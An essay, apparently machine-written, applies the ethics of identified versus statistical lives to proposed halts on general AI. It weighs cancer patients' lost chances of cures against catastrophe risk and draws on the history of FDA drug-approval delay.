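# Identified patients and statistical catastrophe victims in judging restrictions on general AI

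## Identified lives, statistical lives and the restrictions in question

An identified life is the life of a particular person whom others already know to be in danger. A statistical life is a death expected somewhere in a group, where nobody knows in advance who will die. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced both terms in 1968, according to Tomasz Żuradzki's *The normative significance of identifiability* (2018), and writers on the subject still quote his example. In it, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs a costly operation to stay alive until Christmas, and many strangers mail in small donations to pay for it. The same public then hears that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more people will die there of preventable causes. Schelling predicted that hardly anyone would grieve or donate. The contrast is harsher than it needed to be, because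 the operation gives the girl only some months, while some of the hospitals' unnamed patients presumably lose decades.

Restrictions on artificial intelligence raise the same contrast on a larger scale. If governments stop or slow the most capable AI, some people who are sick now may die before a cure that AI would have helped to find. If governments do nothing, there may be a higher risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills most or all living people. Unlike the patients, the victims of such a catastrophe have no case histories yet.

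The economist Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes Schelling's distinction as a practical way to avoid the question of what a human life is worth. Suppose cleaner air lowers the yearly risk of early death by one in 500,000 for each of a million city residents. The city can expect two fewer deaths a year, so the policy saves two statistical lives, though these need not correspond to any two residents whom someone could later identify. An economist can ask what residents would pay for that small reduction in risk without putting a price on anyone's life. Government agencies now use the resulting figure, the value of a statistical life, to judge road safety and pollution rules.

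Banzhaf also describes a case in which analysts left such lives out of their calculation. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts could not see how to quantify the lives of bomber crews, so they gave those lives a weight of zero in their model and recommended swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's senior officers, many of them former pilots, were furious. The analysts had treated the crews as statistical lives, but the former pilots probably saw them as much more than that.

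### What "identified" can mean

The girl differs from the hospital's victims in several ways. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, complained that writers treat the distinction as a simple either-or, when any of several differences could explain people's responses. For the AI case, it helps to separate three of them: whether the victim is visible, whether the victim is determinate, and whether the risk is concentrated.

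A visible victim is someone whose face and story the public knows. In 1987 eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well while television carried the rescue live, and her family received over $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein reckon that similar sums spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children. Schelling's explanation was "the more we know, the more we care". However, the child on a charity's poster represents other patients whom no donor will ever see, so an appeal can feature a visible person even when the money goes to statistical beneficiaries.

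A victim is determinate when it is already settled who will be harmed, whether or not anyone has personal information about them. Żuradzki imagines five women in danger. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four. A rescuer can save Alice or whichever of the four would have died, but not both. Either choice saves one life, and the rescuer knows nothing personal about any of the women. The only difference is that Alice is fixed beforehand as one of those who would die. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, report that even this minimal identification made people more willing to help.

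Żuradzki distinguishes three ways in which a victim can be unidentified. Sometimes the rescuer will learn afterwards who the victim was. Sometimes there is a fact about who it was, but nobody can discover it. And sometimes, he argues, there is no such fact. After a mass vaccination, for example, it may not be true of any particular person that she would have died without it, because nothing settled how the prevented epidemic would have unfolded. He uses "statistical" only for this last case and notes that none of the experiments he knew of had distinguished it from simply not knowing who the victim is.

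Risk is concentrated when one person bears a great deal of it and spread when many people each bear a little. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* describes a collapsed mine. One trapped miner is sure to die unless rescued, but the rescue would use up the money for safety improvements that would lower the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. Either choice saves about one life in expectation. Jenni and Loewenstein treat concentration as a matter of degree. If 120 people are likely to die in an air crash this year, they are 120 among the millions who fly, but after the crash they are 120 out of the 120 on board. The size of the group, and so the concentration of the risk, often depends on who is describing it. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population kills as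 many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody, and Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that it makes sense to treat the two differently.

### The finding and the moral question

The identified-victim effect is the reported tendency to help identified people more than statistical ones. Experiments can show whether people have this tendency and what triggers it, though some recent attempts to replicate the classic results have failed. Experiments can't show whether people ought to have it, because how common or strong a preference is doesn't determine whether it is right.

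The main collection on both questions is *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015), which I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal edited after a 2012 conference. Its contributors come from psychology, public health, law, ethics and public policy. The editors describe an "identified person bias", a greater inclination to help, and to avoid harming, people known to be at high risk of great harm than people who will suffer similar harm but have not yet been identified. The definition covers both helping and harming, which matters for a policy such as a halt, since a halt may count as either. Because the identified people must be at *high* risk, the definition also includes concentration of risk.

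Philosophers and policy scholars have long disagreed about this preference. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Douglas MacLean, who argued in 1986 that rescue efforts for identifiable victims neither make economic sense nor minimize risk, and Allan Gibbard, who argued the same year that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. The dispute has had practical consequences in the debate over AIDS spending in Africa, which Żuradzki summarizes. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued for spending a limited budget on prevention, because it would save more people and a statistical life is as real as an identified one. Others replied that people who are already sick have a claim to treatment even if treating them saves fewer lives overall, and Johann Frick argued that this is partly because they are identified.

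Knowing what causes the preference for identified victims does not settle whether it is justified. Jenni and Loewenstein seem right that if people favor identified victims only because they have seen more of them on television, a policy built on that preference would make help depend on media coverage. But Stefánsson, who defends some priority for identified people, grants that many who show the preference may do so through faulty statistical reasoning. On his view, they would have reached a defensible conclusion for a bad reason. Żuradzki finds none of the main philosophical defenses convincing, and he attacks the arguments themselves without relying on where the intuition comes from.

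### General AI, narrow AI and the proposals of late 2026

General AI is AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, up to and beyond human level. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or reading scans. Patients lose less under a restriction that spares narrow tools than under one that covers all AI, but people who argue about "pausing AI" do not always say which they mean. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a pause would end breakthroughs such as Stanford researchers' use of AI to create viruses that overcome resistant bacteria. Whether a pause would do that depends on which systems it covers.

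By the end of November 2026, American politicians and AI companies had proposed several kinds of restriction, but Congress had passed none of those described here. A pause stops work for a limited time, while a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most fields) has no end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, contains both. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules. Both versions of the bill are in committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Landes reports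 in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and some of them want the measures at the top of the new agenda. But unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again in January. The Trump administration has also ruled out mandatory licensing before new models come out.

Leading AI companies prefer a coordinated slowdown, in which developers continue under shared limits. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Among other measures, he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successors. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people and said developers should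 prove their safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A stricter option is to permit only narrow tools. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill loosely resembles this because it leaves smaller systems alone, but it sorts systems by computing power rather than by what they can do. It would therefore cover a very large narrow system and exempt a general system that needed less computing power.

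### The five-year halt

These proposals differ in length, scope and likely effect, and a dispute about any of them soon turns into a dispute about facts that nobody has. A stipulated case keeps the moral arguments in view. Suppose that work on general AI stops for five years and then resumes, while narrow medical AI continues throughout. Four numbers define this five-year halt:

- 8 billion people are alive.
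- 62 million people die each year, from all causes.
- The halt lowers the chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone by 1 percentage point.
- A patient who will otherwise die within five years has a 2% chance that general AI would bring a cure in time, and the halt removes that chance.

The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Informed people disagree widely about the quantities that the last two represent. The 1 percentage point is an absolute difference, such as a fall in risk from 5% to 4% or from 20% to 19%. The 2% is the added chance of a cure from general AI, beyond what doctors and narrow tools would achieve without it.

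Even in this simple case, the patients are identified as people who are dying but statistical as people whom general AI would save. They are visible, and a dying patient can testify before Congress, which no victim of a future catastrophe can do. We know who is ill, and their risk is about as concentrated as risk can be, because they will die without a cure. But a diagnosis does not establish whom general AI would have cured. On average, general AI would save two in every hundred such patients, and after a halt nobody could ever know which two. In Żuradzki's strict sense, there may be no fact about which two it would have been. Schelling's girl, by contrast, was identified in both ways, because the operation she needed would keep her alive at least until Christmas.

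If the catastrophe kills everyone, we already know who its potential victims are among people alive now. They are all 8 billion people, including the patients if they live long enough. But nobody knows whether the catastrophe will happen or, if it never does, whether the halt prevented it.

Some of the people who stand to lose a cure have not yet been diagnosed. At 62 million deaths a year, about 310 million people will die during the five-year halt, some in accidents that no medicine could prevent. Others are healthy now and will fall ill in the third or fourth year. A woman who will develop pancreatic cancer in three years has as much to lose from the halt as a man who already has a fatal diagnosis, but when the decision is made, no one, including her, knows that she will get it.

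## Sick people in the argument over slowing AI

Real patients and bereaved relatives appear on both sides of the public argument about AI. Executives and politicians mention them most often, usually to argue that AI should advance quickly. People who speak from their own illness or loss are more divided.

### Amodei's father

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for AI companies to slow down, but it begins with Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

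Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei's father died in 2006, and that within three or four years the cure rate for his illness rose from 50% to about 95%. If the new treatment also worked for everyone the old one cured, it would have saved about 45 of every 50 patients who died under the old one, so each of them would have had about a 90% chance of being cured. Few claims that a delay killed a particular person are as strong as this, though his family could hardly have made it in 2006, when the better treatment did not exist.

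Amodei told this story in a July 2025 interview to explain why he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down. He accused some accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, of lacking a "humanistic sense of the benefit of the technology", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. By September 2026 he wanted to slow AI down himself, because he thinks an extra year or two before it reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He says that slowing down does not mean halting and that progress "will still seem fast".

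Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". Building it more slowly does the same kind of harm. If cures come a year or two later, some people will die in the meantime, much as his father died three or four years too soon. Amodei evidently thinks the added safety is worth this harm. So his father's death can't show that slowing AI is wrong, but it does matter for how long a delay the added safety can justify.

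Anthropic's promises so far would do patients almost no harm. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on improving future AI. The promise does not stop anyone from using the model for medicine during that time. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because "there are great benefits to AI", as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. On his view, patients would lose far more than under anything Amodei proposes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for repeatedly opening his essays with AI's great potential and asserting it more than he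 argues for it.

### A carrier who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has more reason than most people to want a cure for cancer. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around the time she learned this, she met Amodei, who worked in a lab that developed early screens for cancer, and he became her mentor. Carriers of her mutation have a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and her mother, who also carries it, developed the disease at 45. In June 2026, at 35, Pierson wrote about her situation in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic a few weeks after surgeons had removed her ovaries.

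Pierson nevertheless hopes that the creation of superhuman AI will be delayed. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting lets people approach the new world more carefully. This is a smaller sacrifice than it may seem, because she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. If she thought general AI would probably protect her by the age of 40, she would be giving up much more by waiting and might choose differently. She can also accept the delay only for herself. Another carrier might refuse, and someone with four months to live does not have time to wait.

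Her case is also hard to classify as identified or statistical. The public knows her name and her risk, but nobody knows whether she will get cancer. Her case falls between those of the man who already has a fatal diagnosis and the woman who doesn't know she will get sick.

### Two people who reject the promise

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Soon after she started medical school in 2011, her father went to the doctor with a cough and learned he had terminal esophageal cancer. The medical literature put five-year survival at 20%. He chose radiation without surgery or chemotherapy and lived another two years. Javorsky (2026) reports in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that when she looked the figure up again 14 years later, it was 21.9%.

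For a patient with one father's disease, being diagnosed a few years earlier or later determined whether she would probably live, but a patient diagnosed with the other father's disease 14 years later would have had almost the same prospects. To judge how much a five-year halt would harm her, a patient would need to know which of these diseases hers resembles, and usually no one can tell her.

Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, interviewed Javorsky for the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology. Harris described an argument they both oppose, that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". On this argument, those people fill an "invisible graveyard", a phrase from older disputes over drug approval. Harris rejects the premise, which he thinks is a false promise companies make to justify a dangerous race and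 avoid regulation. His objection doesn't settle whether slowing AI would amount to letting people die if the promise were true. Harris and Javorsky can set that question aside because they reject the promise, but it still matters to anyone who gives the promise a reasonable chance.

Javorsky also argues that the race harms patients by taking money away from research that could help them now. She expects private investors to spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. The National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, or 1.3% as much. This is a good reason to spend more on cancer research but a weaker reason to halt general AI. The government funds the institute, and a halt would not increase its budget. Some investors might return to biotechnology, but they could equally put their money into something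 with no medical use.

Amodei, Pierson, Javorsky and Harris all speak from illness or bereavement, and none of the four wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who has lost his mother, an aunt and close friends to cancer, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay. In *F Cancer*, he singles out its objection to technosolutionism, roughly the belief that technology will fix the problem by itself. But all of these people have careers in or around AI, so they are a poor sample of the sick. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should prefer faster AI progress, and patients with a year to live who agree with him are probably less likely to publish essays about it.

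### From a diagnosis to a death that a halt causes

A sick person who died during a halt on general AI would have survived without the halt only if several conditions all held. Consider a man whose cancer will kill him in four years unless he gets a new treatment. Without the halt, general AI would have to find a treatment for his particular cancer early enough for trials, approval and manufacturing to finish while he was alive. Narrow AI and ordinary research would have to fail to find an equally good treatment in the same time. He would also have to get general AI's treatment, and it would have to work for him.

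Suppose general AI has a 50% chance of finding the treatment in time and, if it does, there is a 50% chance that other research would have failed to. That leaves 25%. If the trials then have a 25% chance of finishing before he dies, about 6% remains. If there is then a 32% chance that he gets the treatment and it works, the four conditions, each with at least a 25% chance of being met, combine to 2%, the figure in the five-year halt.

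The first three numbers are invented, but the fourth has some basis. Drugs now cure 95% of people with hepatitis C who take them, yet two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to the notes to Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*. That would mean about 32% of patients are cured. A dying man would probably try harder to get treated than someone whose hepatitis has not yet made them ill, but he might be unable to pay. CAR T therapy, a cancer treatment that manufacturers make separately for each patient, costs more than $400,000, Javorsky says in the Center for Humane Technology interview.

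Multiplying in this way can also make the chance look smaller than it is if the figures are estimated separately by mistake. Each figure must be the chance of one condition given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose general AI is equally likely to turn out very good at medicine or rather bad at it. If it is very good, it has a 90% chance of finding the treatment and the trials have a 45% chance of finishing in time. If it is bad, the chances are 10% and 5%. The averages are 50% and 25%, as before, and they multiply to 12.5%. But the chance of both happening is 20.5%, because a system that is good at finding treatments is usually good at speeding up trials too. This raises the man's total from 2% to 3.3%.

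Demsas recounts a story from OpenAI's Greg Brockman about a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalized vaccine. ChatGPT helped him find the people, machines and techniques he needed, though it did not make the vaccine. Similar help could save a human patient without general AI having to discover a new drug. But ChatGPT already exists, and a halt on further work would presumably leave existing systems in use.

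People who say "AI will cure cancer" can mean different kinds of AI. Demsas points out that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says it, he means tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei means AI that improves itself until it can solve almost anything. The five-year halt would block Amodei's approach but not AlphaFold.

### Amodei's forecast for medicine

In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Pierson reports that Amodei thought this might cut cancer deaths by 95%. He had in mind AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, with millions of copies working together.

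There is a good case for the forecast. More than 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, according to Javorsky. She gives this as a reason for doubt, but it also shows how much improved drug design could achieve. If AI raised the share of drugs that work in people from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, without any trial going faster.

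Amodei believes that the trials would go faster too. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* quotes an exchange in which Dwarkesh Patel observed that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei answered that with better drugs, trials might take one year. The statistics of trials give this some support, because detecting a large benefit takes far fewer patients than detecting a small one, and fewer patients can be recruited in much less time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group if the cure rate rises from 50% to 55%. They need only about 12 in each group if it rises from 50% to 95%, as it did for the disease that killed Amodei's father.

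Patients could also gain time if regulators approved promising drugs faster, as Amodei urges in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects many treatments to "work really well out of the blue" and does not want regulators to be excessively skeptical of them. If he is right about the drugs, current approval rules would waste some of the time that AI saves. In a tweet quoted by Transformer, he also called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and accepted the blame for promises that AI companies have not yet kept.

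### Trials, data and biology

The best reply on trials is that even with a better drug, doctors who want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years have to wait five years. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, makes this point in Transformer. Javorsky says that most trials for cancer and Alzheimer's follow people for five or six years. She adds that the quick COVID vaccines are a poor guide because people who caught the virus showed symptoms within 7 to 10 days. Scientists had also spent more than a decade on the underlying mRNA technology before the pandemic.

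The wait depends on the disease, though. If a cancer kills most patients within a year, a real cure would become obvious within a year or two, because patients expected to die would still be alive. Javorsky's own rule is that research can't go faster than the disease progresses, and some diseases progress very fast. Quick results help some of the patients with the least time, but people with slow cancers or Alzheimer's would still have a long wait, because a failing drug and a working one may look alike for years.

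Researchers could shorten the wait by measuring an early predictor of survival, such as a substance in the blood. Amodei and Teslo both want better measures of this sort. But Transformer notes that asking AI to find them is circular, since AI would have to learn from trials that run at today's speed.

People on both sides cite AlphaFold, including those who reply that a lack of data limits medical research. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body. Researchers working by hand had needed about 50 years to do half as many. But AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had recorded structures in a standard form for decades. Nothing comparable exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers have to kill a tumor cell to see what is inside it, so they can't watch that same cell become resistant to a drug. Old lab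 notebooks often omit details that later turned out to matter. General AI could help researchers choose which experiments to run, and companies are already building new data sets, but many measurements would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to age.

Javorsky says that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, and that simulating even a minute of a human body's biology would be infeasible if computer chips covered the Earth. The simulation claim matters less than it seems to, because AlphaFold predicts proteins from examples without simulating their physics, and AI could improve medicine in the same way. The lack of cures is a bigger problem for Amodei, whose forecast requires AI to do something unprecedented for Alzheimer's or heart disease. Still, his own survival is some evidence that medicine can make large gains against cancer without a general cure.

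Javorsky's weakest argument is that medical knowledge has already grown rapidly without producing cures. By some estimates, she says, it doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet drug approvals stayed flat. But Amodei is forecasting better judgment about what to do with research papers, which is different from having more of them. Her evidence is stronger against the idea that hiring more scientists, or copying average ones, would be enough.

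The people making these replies would still allow narrow AI. In her conversation with Harris, Javorsky describes tools that read mammograms, predict whether a compound will be toxic, or tell surgeons whether they have removed a whole tumor. Transformer gives the example of Moderna's cancer vaccine, on which researchers used machine learning. Human trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, after years of laboratory work, yet some people in Silicon Valley took the vaccine as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. If other treatments are developed in the same way, the halt would not delay them.

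Even without a halt, patients might not get the full benefit of general AI. Pierson describes how Anthropic, worried about bioweapons, initially stopped its Fable 5 model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. The company called the limits temporary, but knowledge that helps people design drugs can also help them design weapons, so more capable systems may need similar limits.

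### How far apart the estimates are

Nobody in this debate has put numbers on each condition, so the table uses invented ones to show how much the result depends on them. The second column repeats the example above, the third describes a world where Amodei is largely right, and the fourth one where his critics are.

| Condition | Example | Amodei largely right | Critics largely right |
|---|---|---|---|
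| General AI finds a treatment in time to test it | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Narrow AI and ordinary research would not | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Trials, approval and manufacturing finish in time | 25% | 60% | 10% |
| The patient gets the treatment and it works | 32% | 60% | 32% |
| Chance that the halt costs this patient's life | 2% | 23% | 0.3% |

The highest estimate is about 70 times the lowest, although the estimates within any single row differ by at most a factor of six. If the third column is right, a patient with a few years to live has a serious complaint against a halt. If the fourth is right, she has about a 1 in 300 chance of dying because of the halt. Even that chance would mean many deaths among the tens of millions of people who die of disease each year.

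The timing of the cures matters as much as whether they arrive. Amodei expects them within five to ten years, so even if he is right, many would come too late for a man with four years to live, with or without a halt. A five-year halt might delay them to between ten and fifteen years from now, or somewhat sooner if general AI caught up quickly afterwards. In that case, the people with most to lose are those who, without the cures, would die between about five and fifteen years from now.

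Some of the people who would lose a cure are already ill with slow diseases, and some are carriers like Pierson, but most have no diagnosis yet. The 2% figure for the five-year halt counts only people who would die during the halt, so on Amodei's timetable it misses most of those who would lose a cure. Most of the patients who can testify before Congress today would not be in that group.

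## How drug regulation dealt with seen and unseen victims

Drug regulators have faced a similar mismatch for decades, because the sick people who speak up are often not the people a decision affects most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug is safe and effective enough to sell. It can err by approving a drug that harms people or by keeping a good drug from people who need it.

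The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok describe in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* how differently the public reacts to victims of a harmful drug and victims of a delayed one. Suppose a new drug makes a boy called Tommy gravely ill. Reporters film him in the hospital, and if he dies they interview his parents and people blame the FDA. If Tommy instead has a disease that a drug still awaiting approval would cure, his parents and doctors will probably never learn that the drug would have cured him, so they have nobody to blame.

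Thalidomide, a sedative, is the standard example of a harmful drug that regulators allowed. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports that pregnant women took it around 1960 in West Germany and other countries, and some 10,000 babies had severely defective limbs or other birth defects. The FDA had not yet approved the drug when the news broke. Gieringer estimates that approval would have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 people in the United States. Nobody can name those people because the disaster did not happen there, but the European children showed the American public what the FDA had prevented. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules and required companies to prove that new drugs work.

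Gieringer thinks the FDA was mostly lucky. Researchers failed to find thalidomide's effects in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so further laboratory studies might well have missed them too. If every country had been as cautious as the United States, the FDA would have had no European cases to learn from.

Fear of blame can slow approval even when nobody doubts the drug. Henry Miller, who headed the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look terrible if anything went wrong. This is only one story, from a man who became a prominent critic of the agency, but the supervisor's reasoning is easy to understand.

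### The invisible graveyard

In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, Tabarrok writes that people who die because the FDA failed to approve a good drug are "buried in an invisible graveyard". In *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), on Marginal Revolution, he argues that because nobody sees these deaths, people undercount the harm from longer trials, which biases decisions toward delay. Showing that the FDA is too cautious, though, requires an estimate of how many people die this way.

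In 1985 Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, tried to compare the deaths caused by slow drug approval with the harm it prevented. He estimated that between 1950 and 1977 new drugs cut the yearly American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people, mostly by controlling high blood pressure and preventing strokes. That is an improvement of about 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year later, a population of about 200 million would have had some 3,700 to 7,600 more deaths each year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. The FDA was taking 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs, so Gieringer estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. (The lowest figure leaves out tuberculosis, whose main drugs came before 1950.) Judging by drug disasters abroad, he thought the FDA's caution spared only 5,000 to 10,000 Americans per decade from death or serious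 injury.

Gieringer admits that the figures for each disease are "best guess" estimates. He also assumes that a delay in approval postpones every later benefit by the same amount, an assumption he grants is probably too strong. Doctors were slow to use drugs for high blood pressure for over a decade after the first approvals, so a slightly later approval might have caused few deaths. Most of the gains he measured came from drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when reviews were quick. His range therefore projects how many people would die from delay if later drugs were as good as those of the 1950s, rather than counting people who died waiting. The true harm could also be greater, since he leaves out nonfatal illness and drugs that never reached the market.

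His example of the heart drug timolol is more direct. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers published a trial suggesting that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, timolol would have saved some 4,000 to 5,800 of the people who died during those seven months. Nobody could have named them, because some heart patients survive without the drug and others die despite taking it. A similar drug, propranolol, was already on sale, and doctors could legally have prescribed it for the same purpose. Gieringer says they were usually reluctant to, so the FDA is not solely to blame for these deaths.

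David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine, dismisses the claim that FDA delay has deprived Americans of hundreds of thousands of years of life as "evidence-light". He was answering an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that cited two calculations. In one, University of Chicago economists estimated that faster approvals in the early 1990s saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away 56,000. Gorski suspects that they mistook a correlation for a cause. In the other, cancer researchers calculated that 282,000 years of life would be lost if a lung cancer drug that cures only 1% of patients were delayed by five years. Gorski objects that this is a thought experiment and that nobody has shown such a delay happened. His objection is fair if the figure is cited as a record of deaths. But if a drug does cure 1% of patients,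 delaying it for five years will lead to more deaths.

Approving drugs in a hurry can also harm patients. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, found that drugs the FDA approves just before its legal deadlines are more likely to need new safety labels or to leave the market later, the Harvard Gazette reports. The number of people who die waiting for drugs therefore can't settle how cautious the FDA should be, because some of those deaths result from caution that saved others. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. For diseases like pancreatic cancer, which kill most patients and have no good treatment, they calculated that the best figure was 27.9%, since a patient who will soon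 die anyway has less to fear from a bad drug and more to lose by waiting. The best figure was different for less deadly diseases.

### Patients who spoke for the unseen

In 1988 hundreds of ACT UP activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest an approval process that they believed was killing AIDS patients. The protesters included people who expected to die waiting for drugs. The FDA (2018) says in its own history that the protest pushed it to write new rules for faster approval. David Kessler, who became commissioner in 1990, has since seemed to suggest that the drugs would have come eventually anyway. The activist Peter Staley complained to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that Kessler was leaving the activists out of the story.

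In 1992 the FDA issued the accelerated approval rules, which let it approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients live longer, if the drug improves a measurement that probably predicts a benefit. For AIDS drugs the measurement was a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. In return, the company must promise to do further studies after the drug goes on sale.

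ddC, made by Hoffmann-La Roche, was the first drug through, in June 1992. It disappointed Mark Harrington, one of the activists who had campaigned for speed. In the only solid trial, Harrington (1996) writes, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on the older drug AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use alongside AZT on thin evidence, and Roche never did the follow-up studies it had promised. So in 1994, when Roche wanted early approval for another drug, saquinavir, after testing it on fewer than 300 people for less than six months, Harrington's organization and three others urged the FDA to wait.

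Other activists vilified them. Harrington replied that the patients officials saw at FDA hearings did not represent most people with HIV. Those patients had good doctors and wanted every new drug, while most people with HIV lacked good access to care and did not want to take a toxic drug that might not work. His campaign produced better evidence. Roche doubled one of its trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000, and in 1996 another drug company, Abbott, reported the results of a trial his group had designed, in which its drug ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. But later that year Roche showed that saquinavir also prolonged survival when patients took it with an older drug. Some people may therefore have died because they could not get saquinavir earlier, and nobody knows who they were.

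Cancer patients tried the courts instead. The Abigail Alliance is named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer in 2001, at 21, after failing to get experimental drugs. It sued on behalf of terminally ill adults with no approved treatment left, so that they could buy drugs that had passed Phase I, the small early trials that check whether a drug is safe enough for wider testing (Rogers, 2006). In May 2006 a panel of three appeal court judges ruled two to one that these patients had a constitutional right to decide for themselves whether to accept the risk of taking such drugs. The full court set that decision aside, and in August 2007 it ruled eight to two that no right to experimental drugs is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition" (FDA Law Blog, *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case*, 2007). Judge Judith Rogers, who had written the earlier opinion,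 accused her colleagues of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes".

Congress later granted much of what the court had refused. The Right to Try Act of May 2018 lets people with life-threatening diseases seek experimental drugs without asking the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018), 40 states had already passed similar laws. Supporters of the federal act gave it identified beneficiaries by naming it after four people, Trickett Wendler, Frank Mongiello, Jordan McLinn and Matthew Bellina.

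Few people seem to have used the Right to Try Act. Companies reported supplying 12 drugs under it up to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients. President Trump says the law has saved thousands of lives, but the fact-checking site FactCheck.org found nothing to support this (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026). The FDA already had a program called expanded access, under which doctors can request an unapproved drug for a single patient. From 2019 to 2023 it approved 17,806 of 17,964 such requests, so the law let patients bypass an agency that was turning down about 32 a year. Under either route a company can still refuse to supply its drug, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, says companies refuse far more often than the FDA does.

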